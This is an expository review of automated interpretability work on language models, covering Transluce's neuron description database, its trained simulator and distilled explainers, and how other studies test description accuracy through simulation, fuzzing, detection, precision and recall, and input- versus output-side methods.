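Five random texts will rarely expose a description that is only slightly too broad. Suppose the reinforcement-learning neuron were described as "terms related to machine learning". Random web pages and chats rarely mention machine learning, so five of them probably won't reveal the mistake. The 20 exemplars may lower the score a little if they contain other machine-learning words on which the neuron is inactive. Choi and colleagues noticed this problem when they tried out Monitor. They concluded that steering needs descriptions that also rule out related contexts where the neuron is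 inactive, and a score that measures how well descriptions do this.

The description with the highest of 25 scores may have won partly because it happened to suit these particular texts. Choi and colleagues therefore checked the winning descriptions of 100 random neurons on the test split, which they had not used to choose them. The test scores were often slightly lower, with an average difference of 0.04, but they correlated highly with the validation scores. Apart from the comparison with human descriptions, all the scores in their results are validation scores, so they are probably a few hundredths too high. They say that using the test split throughout would have cost too much. They estimate that it would have taken 116 GPU hours for the whole database, which is only about $200 at the rate they paid for the rest of the simulation.

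The high correlation is reassuring because scores for individual units can be very unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used a prompted simulator to score dictionary features from two language models, and varied which activating examples the pipeline drew. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. For simulation scores it was about zero in both models, even though the averages had looked steady. A feature that scored well on one draw was therefore no more likely than others to score well on the next. Choi and colleagues always used the 20 strongest exemplars instead of a random draw, which may explain why their scores were more repeatable. They also kept the same description for both splits, so their check doesn't cover variation from generating the description.

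### Two distilled explainers

Once Choi and colleagues had a simulator, they could use it to select descriptions for training better explainers. Training a model on the best outputs of another model, or of a procedure that takes more compute, is a form of distillation.

Choi and colleagues first had the ordinary GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 random neurons, and used the simulator to pick the best of each 50. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce these 4,000 winning descriptions from the neurons' exemplars. For the released database, the resulting explainer wrote 25 candidates per polarity, and they again used the simulator to pick the best.

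For the second distillation, they took the database's descriptions of 8,000 random neurons and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write them:

| Explainer | Learned from | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o-mini | no neuron descriptions | writing training data for the next explainer |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | best of 50 by the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 2,000 neurons | writing the released database |
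| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | best of 25 by the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, 8,000 neurons | public release of the weights |

A distilled explainer can outperform the model it learned from because it trains only on that model's best attempts. Choi and colleagues report that the ordinary GPT-4o-mini would need 150 samples to match the fine-tuned version's score with 50. They sampled at most 50, so they presumably extrapolated the 150 from the fitted curve. The second distillation raised scores again, but by much less. Choi and colleagues still used GPT-4o-mini for the database because OpenAI's service generated descriptions faster than their own GPUs could.

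The opening summary of Transluce's report is slightly confusing because it lists the database together with the weights of an explainer fine-tuned to produce such descriptions. The public weights are those of the Llama explainer, which did not generate the database. Transluce released both *llama_8b_explainer* and *llama_8b_simulator* under the permissive MIT licence, so other researchers can describe and score neurons themselves, but they can't rerun the model that generated the released descriptions. By December 2025, Transluce had also published a newer simulator for explanations of features in Llama-3.1-8B.

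### The cost

Scoring the database's candidates took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174. Writing them cost $15,951, bringing the total to $21,125, or about 4.6 cents per neuron and 2.3 cents per description.

This total leaves out finding the exemplars and training the models. Finding the exemplars probably took much less compute than the 573 million simulations, because it meant running Llama once over roughly two million short texts. The human annotator in Choi and colleagues' comparison took 3.6 minutes per description. At that pace, describing both polarities of every neuron would take one person about 55,000 hours.

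### Scores by layer

The average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises again, whereas in GPT-2 XL scores fell with depth. Choi and colleagues found the same dip with all three explainers on a sample of 2,000 neurons, so the dip isn't specific to one explainer. But all three used the same simulator, which may be worse at predicting the kinds of activity common around layer 11. *NeuronScope*, which used different explainers but a similar kind of simulator, also scored lower in layer 10 of Llama (0.39) than in layer 5 (0.51) or layer 20 (0.52).

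In most layers, the most common scores are close to 0.5 or higher, while scores in OpenAI's study were mostly near zero. The score distributions for layers 14 to 18, 30 and 31 have two peaks. These layers might contain two groups of neurons, only one of which has a pattern that fits in a phrase, but Choi and colleagues don't investigate this.

The improvement over OpenAI's average of 0.151 reflects changes in the subject model, the texts and the simulator, as well as any improvement in the descriptions. The simulator alone makes a large difference. On 100 random neurons, the same Transluce descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with a prompted one. Squaring these correlations gives about 37% and 14% of the variance in the activations.

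### Against a human expert

Those 100 neurons come from a comparison with human-written descriptions. Four experts described several random neurons, and the one with consistently higher scores then described the 100. This expert was one of the report's authors.

For each neuron, the expert saw the same set of exemplars as the explainer, for one polarity picked at random, but not the automated description. The expert could score a draft with the simulator on the validation texts and then revise it, and wrote 3.01 descriptions per neuron on average. The whole job took six hours. Choi and colleagues then took the best human description and the best of the explainer's 25, both according to the validation texts, and scored them on the test texts. They did this with their own simulator and with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no special training and used OpenAI's prompting method:

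| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons on which the automated description scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 0.000000004 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 |

Choi and colleagues' main claim is that the descriptions have "similar quality to a human expert on automated metrics". This is modest as a summary of the metric results, because the automated descriptions scored higher than the human expert's with both simulators. The lead is less certain with the prompted simulator, where a p-value of 0.02 suggests a true average lead between about 0.01 and 0.07.

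But the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had about three, so we can't infer from the result how a single machine description compares with a single human one. Even GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, had done worse than people in the study by Bills and colleagues. The expert did have the advantage of being able to learn from each draft's score, while the explainer's attempts were independent.

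The "human expert" was one person working quickly. Choosing the annotator with the highest simulator scores makes the human baseline strong on this metric, but it may also have selected someone whose phrasing happens to suit the simulator. In 3.6 minutes, an annotator can read exemplars and adjust a phrase, but can't run experiments. The researchers who described image neurons for comparison with MAIA typically ran seven rounds of experiments.

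Choi and colleagues also call the descriptions "qualitatively similar" to human ones, but they report no blind test in which people read both and judged which was more accurate or useful. The comparison supports the narrower claim that, for predicting activations on mostly top exemplars, the best of 25 automated descriptions does at least as well as one an expert wrote in a few minutes.

### A simulator trained on the descriptions it scores

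Choi and colleagues trained the simulator on descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, then used it to select the training data for the next explainer, choose that explainer's descriptions for the database, and produce most of the scores they report. If the simulator wrongly gives high scores to a certain way of writing, each of these steps will produce more of that writing, and the scores will still go up.

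For example, suppose GPT-4o-mini tends to write "specific terms" when a neuron is active on the last word of a phrase. After enough examples, the simulator could learn to predict activity on last words whenever a description contains "specific terms". Its predictions would be correct and the description would score high, but a person reading the description couldn't tell that the neuron is active on last words. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can teach the simulator patterns like this, which people can't interpret. They suggest asking people to predict activations from descriptions and training the simulator to make the same predictions.

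The scores with the prompted 70B model are the best available evidence on this worry. That model had never trained on the pipeline's descriptions, yet the automated descriptions kept a lead of about a tenth over the human ones. Switching to it lowered both sets of scores by about 38%. If the trained simulator relied heavily on a code peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, the automated descriptions should have lost more than the human ones. However, the expert had revised descriptions to raise their scores on the trained simulator, so the human ones may also be partly tailored to it.

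Choi and colleagues also point out that neurons with high-scoring automated descriptions tend to have high-scoring human ones. They take this as a good sign, though not a guarantee, that the simulator's scores match people's judgments of which neurons are hard to describe. This is weaker evidence, because some neurons, such as one that responds only to "Toronto", are easy for everyone to describe. The correlation would therefore appear even if the simulator scored every machine-written description too high.

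The simulator may have another shortcut, because it started as a copy of the subject model. While it reads a text, it may compute something close to the activation it has to predict. A description too vague to be much use to a person might then be enough for the simulator to find the right internal signal. The test with the prompted 70B model partly addresses this too, because that model is a different network.

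Other researchers have tested the descriptions without a simulator. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each description, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five neutral ones. A description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation, so a useless one would pass about half the time. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for descriptions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated with GPT-4o-mini from Transluce's activation data, without the selection step.

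Transluce's extra work removed nearly a third of the failures, which is good evidence that it improved more than Transluce's own score. But the ordinary descriptions already did fairly well on this test, which is lenient because a description passes even if it covers only one of the things that activate the neuron.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to Transluce's descriptions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split each neuron's input weights into several directions linked to particular words, described each direction, and merged the results into one description per polarity. They compared these with Transluce's descriptions on 150 Llama neurons. A Gemini model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that better explained the activation. It chose the new descriptions more often in nearly every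 setting, with the largest margins on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where it chose them in 63% to 69% of comparisons.

Transluce's pipeline writes and selects descriptions using mostly top exemplars, so it makes sense that the descriptions do worst on moderate activations. But Avrahamy and colleagues showed the judge only texts on which the neuron was active. A description that lists many topics has an advantage in such a test, and it isn't penalized for including topics that don't activate the neuron.

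## What a high description score does and does not show

Transluce's descriptions of 100 random neurons had an average simulation score of 0.61, so a simulator could use them to predict activations fairly well on the test texts, most of which were strong exemplars. The descriptions could still be wrong about how the neurons respond to other texts.

### Too broad or too narrow

In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI uses the example of a dictionary feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. A description that is too broad lowers precision, the share of predicted activations that occur, and one that is too narrow lowers recall, the share of real activations that the description predicts.

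Suppose a corpus of a million short texts contains "stop" 1,000 times, each time in a different text. It comes after "don't" 60 times and after "won't" 40 times. To keep the arithmetic simple, the feature is either on or off. The last two columns show the correlation between predicted and real activations, first on a test like Transluce's, with 20 strong exemplars and five random texts, and then on the whole corpus:

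| Description | Precision | Recall | Score on the test | Score on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the test, the broad description gets a perfect score, although nine out of ten of its predictions would be wrong on the corpus. The simulator marks every "stop", and every "stop" in the exemplars activates the feature. Only the random texts could reveal the mistake. About one text in 1,000 contains a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature, so the chance that five random texts include one is about 0.5%. The narrow description scores lower because eight of the 20 exemplars have "won't".

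EleutherAI concludes that simulation is biased toward recall. The last column shows that the choice of texts causes this bias, not the correlation formula.

### Detection, fuzzing and related tests

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues tried simpler tests, mostly on dictionary features. For each feature, they used 100 texts that activate it, spread evenly over its range of activation strengths, and 100 random texts that don't.

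In detection, a judge model reads the description and five short texts, and answers yes or no for each text as a whole. If the description is about positions in American football, the judge should answer yes for a text about "tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. For example, marking "tight end" would be right, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence on football coaches would be wrong.

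The other two tests, surprisal scoring and embedding scoring, don't ask the judge a direct question. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probability a language model assigns to a text when it follows the description instead of the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should raise the probability of activating texts more than that of other texts. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the texts into vectors, then checks whether the activating texts are closer to the description than the other texts are.

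Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on 800 descriptions and, for 81 descriptions, with human ratings. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the descriptions in the same order:

| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (all at once) | – | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
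| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |

Fuzzing agrees well with simulation because both are about which tokens are active. Detection, embedding and surprisal are about whole texts, and they agree better with each other (0.62 to 0.79) than with simulation.

Different tests can give the same description very different scores. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could tell that "is" was correctly marked, but such verbs appear in so many texts that the description didn't help it pick out the active ones. A description of web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of the link were active. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

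None of this solves the "stop" problem. A hundred random inactive texts would probably not include "stop", and if one did, the broad description would lead to only one wrong answer out of 200. Paulo and colleagues recognise this and suggest replacing the random texts with near misses, such as texts that activate a similar feature.

EleutherAI also tried having a model write ten texts from the description and counting how many activate the feature. This test would catch the broad description, since "stop the car" wouldn't activate the feature. A significant fraction of the descriptions they tested did not produce texts that activated the feature. But the test can miss narrow descriptions, because a model given a description that mentions only "don't" will never write "won't". In EleutherAI's early fuzzing results, the judge "utterly" failed to recognise wrongly marked examples, even though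 the marks were on random tokens.

### OpenAI's most confident explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured precision and recall directly. They took 300 random explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons from those to which OpenAI's method had given a simulation score of at least 0.8. (They count about 1,700 of these, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000.)

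To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. In both tests, any activation above zero counted as firing.

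Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neurons did not fire in about a third of the cases that their explanations covered, and the explanations missed half of the cases in which the neurons fired. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The recall figure may slightly understate how good the explanations are, because a barely active neuron counts the same as a strongly active one. But the same rule makes high precision easier to achieve, since any activity counts in the explanation's favor, so a precision of 0.64 is a weak result. Huang and colleagues also found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.1) between an explanation's simulation score and its accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because all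 300 were between 0.8 and 1.

Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. Transluce's "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" is vague in the same way. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, but somebody using the explanations would still have to guess what they cover. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language or another formal notation.

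They also tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is" and saved a neuron's activation. Then they ran it on "The year after 2023 is" with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024.

They did this with groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which together make up about 27% of OpenAI's explanations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. The explanations did better than that for numbers, but still much worse than a simple search for neurons whose activations correlated with the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

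So the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding them. This doesn't show that the highest-scoring explanations are useless for choosing neurons to edit, because the groups must have included many explanations that scored well below 0.8.

### Testing the metrics

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng examine the scoring formulas. They point out that nearly every evaluation compares two lists: the unit's activation on each input, and whether the description applies to that input. Researchers can therefore damage a correct description in a known way and see whether the score drops.

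The missing labels test removes half of the description's labels at random, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random ones until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if its score drops on more than 90% of units in both tests. The drop can be tiny, at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results on real networks for some metrics used in earlier work:

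| Metric | Used in | Score drops when too narrow | Score drops when too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on randomly chosen inputs | later work on image networks | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | OpenAI's study | 88% | 60% |
| Share of top inputs that fit the description | human ratings of top images | 99% | 0% |
| Difference in average activation | CoSy and, in a similar form, MAIA | 60% | 99% |
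| AUC, in the form that CoSy uses | CoSy | 53% | 100% |

The 0% is unsurprising if people look only at a unit's top images, because a broader description fits at least as many of them as a narrower one. For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" fits every top image as well as "pet" does.

CoSy and MAIA have the opposite weakness, because they generate test pictures from the description. Given the description "dog", an image generator produces pictures of dogs, all of which activate the pet neuron. The test includes no cats, so the description's score doesn't drop for omitting them. A high score on either kind of test is therefore more convincing when the description also scores well on the other.

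Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tried the metrics on units with known functions, such as the final neurons of a classifier. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. The correlation metric averaged 0.88 on randomly chosen inputs, the best of all the metrics, but only 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

Strong inputs made up half of their top-and-random samples and 80% of the inputs in Transluce's tests. Transluce's scores therefore probably penalize broad descriptions no more than theirs do, although nobody has run these checks on Transluce's scores. Random text alone makes a stricter test, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on it than on a mixture of top and random fragments.

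### Good scores from random networks

A description can be right about a unit without revealing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on randomly weighted versions of the same models, which are useless at predicting text. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

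Among the larger models, the random ones scored about as well as the trained ones. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

That control suggests that the good scores come from regularities in the input text. In an ordinary random network, the word "trainers" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers preserve enough of this regularity for an SAE to find it. In one untrained model, Heap and colleagues found a feature that fired on "trainers". Such a feature is easy to describe and score, but it doesn't reflect anything the network has learned to do with the text.

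Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens than features in random networks did, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. The average score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. They recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract features are.

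Paulo and colleagues ran the reverse control, using a random SAE on a trained Gemma model. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. So an SAE has to be trained to get good scores, though it can apparently get them even on an untrained model.

Heap and colleagues studied dictionary features, so it isn't clear how descriptions of MLP neurons would score. Describing 2,000 neurons of a randomised Llama would cost about $92 at Transluce's price of 4.6 cents per neuron, plus the cost of finding new exemplars. That seems a small amount to spend to learn how much of the average score depends on training.

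### Weaker activations

Paulo and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of exemplars can matter. One feature fires most strongly on "buffer" but also fires on "buff" and "Buffy". The description written from its top exemplars mentions only buffers and scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. The one written from exemplars across the whole range of activation strengths includes the other words and scored 0.95 and 0.93.

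For a feature about food and leftovers, the description based on the top examples scored 0.89 on both tests. The full range of examples produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54.

Paulo and colleagues note that using the whole range would offer no advantage if the tests used only the most strongly activating texts. Those texts make up most of Transluce's tests.

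Neuron descriptions score much lower on tests that include weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues described neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active on a token. The median scores were 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.53 on detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar score of 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary transformer, on a detection test where guessing would score 0.5.

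These results aren't directly comparable with Transluce's average correlation of 0.61, because Paulo and colleagues used a different explainer and didn't choose the best of 25 descriptions, which would probably have raised their scores. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a short phrase often fits a neuron's strongest activations without fitting most of the others.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

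If a neuron fires on both Bible verses and tax forms, a description of only one is too narrow, and a phrase that covers both may be too vague to be useful. The obvious remedy is to write more than one description.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups the texts that activate a unit before describing them. For each unit, PRISM takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% by average activation and sorts them into five clusters of similar texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from the 20 texts in it that activate the unit most. PRISM treats a low average similarity between the five descriptions as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic.

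OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The top 1% is still a small part of the neuron's activity, and PRISM uses only positive activations, so it would miss all of a neuron's negative activations in Llama.

The paper reports more accurate descriptions than existing methods produce. Its own sanity check shows why such comparisons need care. The score is the AUC between texts written from a description and ordinary texts:

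| GPT-2 XL neurons | Best of five descriptions | Average of five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's descriptions | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Descriptions from randomly chosen other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

When only the best of five descriptions counts, even descriptions of the wrong neurons score 0.65. Comparing PRISM's best description with another method's only description would therefore be unfair. PRISM's average scores are a better guide, and they show a real but modest advantage over random descriptions. The test also generates its texts from the descriptions, which favors the narrow descriptions that clustering tends to produce.

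*NeuronScope* starts from the descriptions instead of the texts. It splits a neuron's broad descriptions into parts and groups the parts by meaning. GPT-4o then rewrites a representative of each group for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o proposes eight new versions, and a simulator fine-tuned from Llama picks the best.

The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages may be too high for typical neurons, because the sample was the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. Rewriting raised simulation scores by about 0.05 in Llama, 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma and 0.10 in Qwen.

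Those gains are measured against the same system without the rewriting step, so they don't show that several descriptions are better than one. Some of the improvement may also come from choosing from up to 40 more candidates, as in best-of-k sampling. A fairer test of the feedback would compare it with 40 independent attempts.

The comparison with Transluce's method consists only of examples, and they aren't all persuasive. For one Llama neuron, the Transluce-style description lists American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, and notes that they often appear near the name of a university or a state. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and the names of any towns in the world. These overlap, since the third includes nearly everything in the other two. If the third were right, the neuron would also fire on Paris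 and Tokyo. The Transluce-style description is easier to use and may well be more accurate. Scoring both versions on a large random sample of text would help settle which is more accurate.

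## Input-side and output-side descriptions

The pipelines so far mostly produce input-side descriptions, which describe the inputs that make a unit fire. An output-side description describes how the firing affects the model's output, and the two can be quite different.

The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a short version of the paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A dictionary feature in layer 19 fires most strongly on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". It seems to promote the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", so it probably helps the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". Neuronpedia describes the feature as "References to political events and milestones". That's a fair summary of the inputs, but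 amplifying the feature to get more text about politics might produce text about dates instead.

A neuron can respond to one thing and affect another. A Llama neuron reads from the residual stream with two lists of weights and writes to it with a third, and training doesn't force the third to match the other two. A mismatch is often useful because the model has to predict the next token rather than repeat the last one. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, for instance, fires on the word "is" but affects whether the model names a state or its capital.

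### Projecting output weights onto the vocabulary

The cheapest output-side method needs no text at all. It treats the neuron's output weights as if they were the final state of the residual stream and computes which tokens they would favor:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model applies just before its output, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result w has one number per token, which estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit. Logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities.

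Take an invented model whose residual stream has only two numbers, and a neuron with v = (0.7, 0.1). Llama's version of LayerNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which is 0.5 here, giving (1.4, 0.2) if we ignore the learned weights in this step. For three tokens, the projection is then:

| Token | Row of W_U | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | (2, 1) | 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 | 3.0 |
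| election | (0, 1) | 1.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| never | (−1, 2) | 1.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 | −1.0 |

The neuron promotes "year", hardly affects "election" and suppresses "never". When its activation is negative, it adds the reverse direction and promotes "never". In Llama, then, each polarity has its own output side too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show GPT-4o-mini the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens together and ask it for a description. They acknowledge that their method does not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones.

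The projection skips the layers between the neuron and the output. A neuron in layer 3 may matter mainly because it activates neurons in layer 10, in which case the tokens closest to its own direction may be irrelevant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from this method predicted output effects worst in early layers and improved gradually with depth. The rescaling also discards the size of v, so a neuron with tiny output weights gets the same list of tokens as one with large weights in the same direction.

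### Amplifying a unit and watching the tokens

A second method, TokenChange, accounts for the later layers by running the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take 32 random text excerpts of 32 tokens each and run the model on them twice, once normally and once with the unit fixed at a high activation. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions and excerpts, then give GPT-4o-mini the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

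The average can hide effects that depend on context. For example, a unit that promotes "year" only after the name of an event would have little effect on most random excerpts. The high activation may also put the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Like the projection, TokenChange can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens, so it would struggle with a unit that tracks position in a sentence.

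Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that both methods need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than finding exemplars in 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The estimate is plausible for the projection but doubtful for TokenChange. One pass over those 3.2 million tokens yields exemplars for every unit, while TokenChange needs a separate run of 1,024 tokens for each unit. TokenChange should therefore take more computation than the exemplar search for more than 3,125 units. Running TokenChange on all of Llama's neurons would take about 470 million tokens, while Transluce's search for exemplars used roughly 190 million.

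### Input and output scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the methods on their sample of Llama neurons and on dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small. In their input-based test, a description passes if sentences written from it activate the unit more than neutral sentences do.

For the output-based test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the unit fixed at each of four values, two positive and two negative. This gives 12 short texts. The experimenters choose values that shift the model's next-token probabilities by set amounts, because too small a shift has no visible effect and too large a shift produces gibberish. They also generate a set of 12 texts from each of two random units in the same way. A judge model then uses the description to choose which of the three sets came from the described unit, so random guessing would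 be right a third of the time.

| Description based on | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output | Gemma features, input | Gemma features, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 85.6% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Exemplars, with Transluce's selection | 89.8% | 39.0% | – | – |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three kinds of evidence in one prompt | 86.2% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 64.9% |
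| All three descriptions joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% | 57.7% | 66.9% |

The Gemma features in the table come from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Their input scores are lower partly because an SAE feature is often inactive on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure.

All the output scores for Llama's neurons are poor. If the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't help, the projection's score of 45.8% means it helped for about 19% of neurons, and Transluce's 39.0% means about 9%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found low output scores for dictionary features of MLP blocks. They suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which would make their units harder to steer.

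The test is also somewhat unfair to Transluce's descriptions, because each covers only one polarity and half of the texts come from pushing the neuron the other way. The projection method shows the explainer the tokens at both ends, so its descriptions can cover both halves. This difference may explain some of the gap between 39.0% and 45.8%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining input and output evidence gives the best descriptions on both tests. This is clearly true for the Gemma features in the table, but not for Llama's neurons. Transluce's descriptions have the best input score for those neurons, an exception the paper mentions. The projection has the best output score, though its 1.2-point lead over the joined descriptions is within the margin of error. Joining the three is still a reasonable compromise, because it scores only a few points below the best method on either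 test.

They also compared input-side and output-side descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the feature for events and dates. For another 23%, the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So even when both descriptions were apparently right, either one alone was often incomplete.

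Output-side evidence can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Neuronpedia had classified some Gemma features as "dead" because they never fired on its texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and wrote prompts from their output-side descriptions and associated tokens. They activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features, usually with just one token after the marker that opens a text. This shows that many of the features seemed dead only because of the choice of texts. It doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate, since a feature counted as revived if any of 1,600 prompts activated it.

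### Intervention scoring

The three-way choice only tests whether the judge can recognise a unit's effect. Intervention scoring, from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measures how much easier the description is to predict after someone has read the altered text:

score = average log p(description | text with intervention) − average log p(description | ordinary text)

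A language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose the description is "words about reputation", and its log probability averages −20 after ordinary text and −14 after text generated with the feature amplified. The score is the difference, 6. If amplifying the feature had no effect, or an effect unrelated to reputation, the score would be around zero.

The effect of a strong enough intervention is easy to describe for almost any unit. If the intervention makes the model write "reputation" over and over, the description is obvious but not very informative about what the unit normally does. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of equal strength. Strength is the average shift in next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, as in the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

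The reputation feature comes from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. It makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs, because it fires wherever such words are likely to come next. To predict its activity from the input, a reader would have to work out what the model was about to write, which is much harder than noticing the pattern in the words it writes.

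*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares intervention scores for output-side descriptions of features in layer 32 with fuzzing scores for input-side descriptions of the same features. The two scores had a slightly negative correlation, so a feature with a low fuzzing score may still have a describable role. In two control tests, features from an untrained SAE and randomly assigned descriptions both scored lower, as expected. However, layer 32 is fairly close to the output, where effects on words are easiest to see.

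Interventions like these show what a unit does when it is forced to be active, but they can't explain why the model gave a particular answer, because the unit may have been only weakly active on that prompt, or its effect may have depended on other units.

### Describing groups of neurons by their role in an answer

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from particular answers and uses attribution to describe both the input and output sides of a neuron. It builds on the team's earlier method for finding neuron circuits. For each prompt, it keeps the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens.

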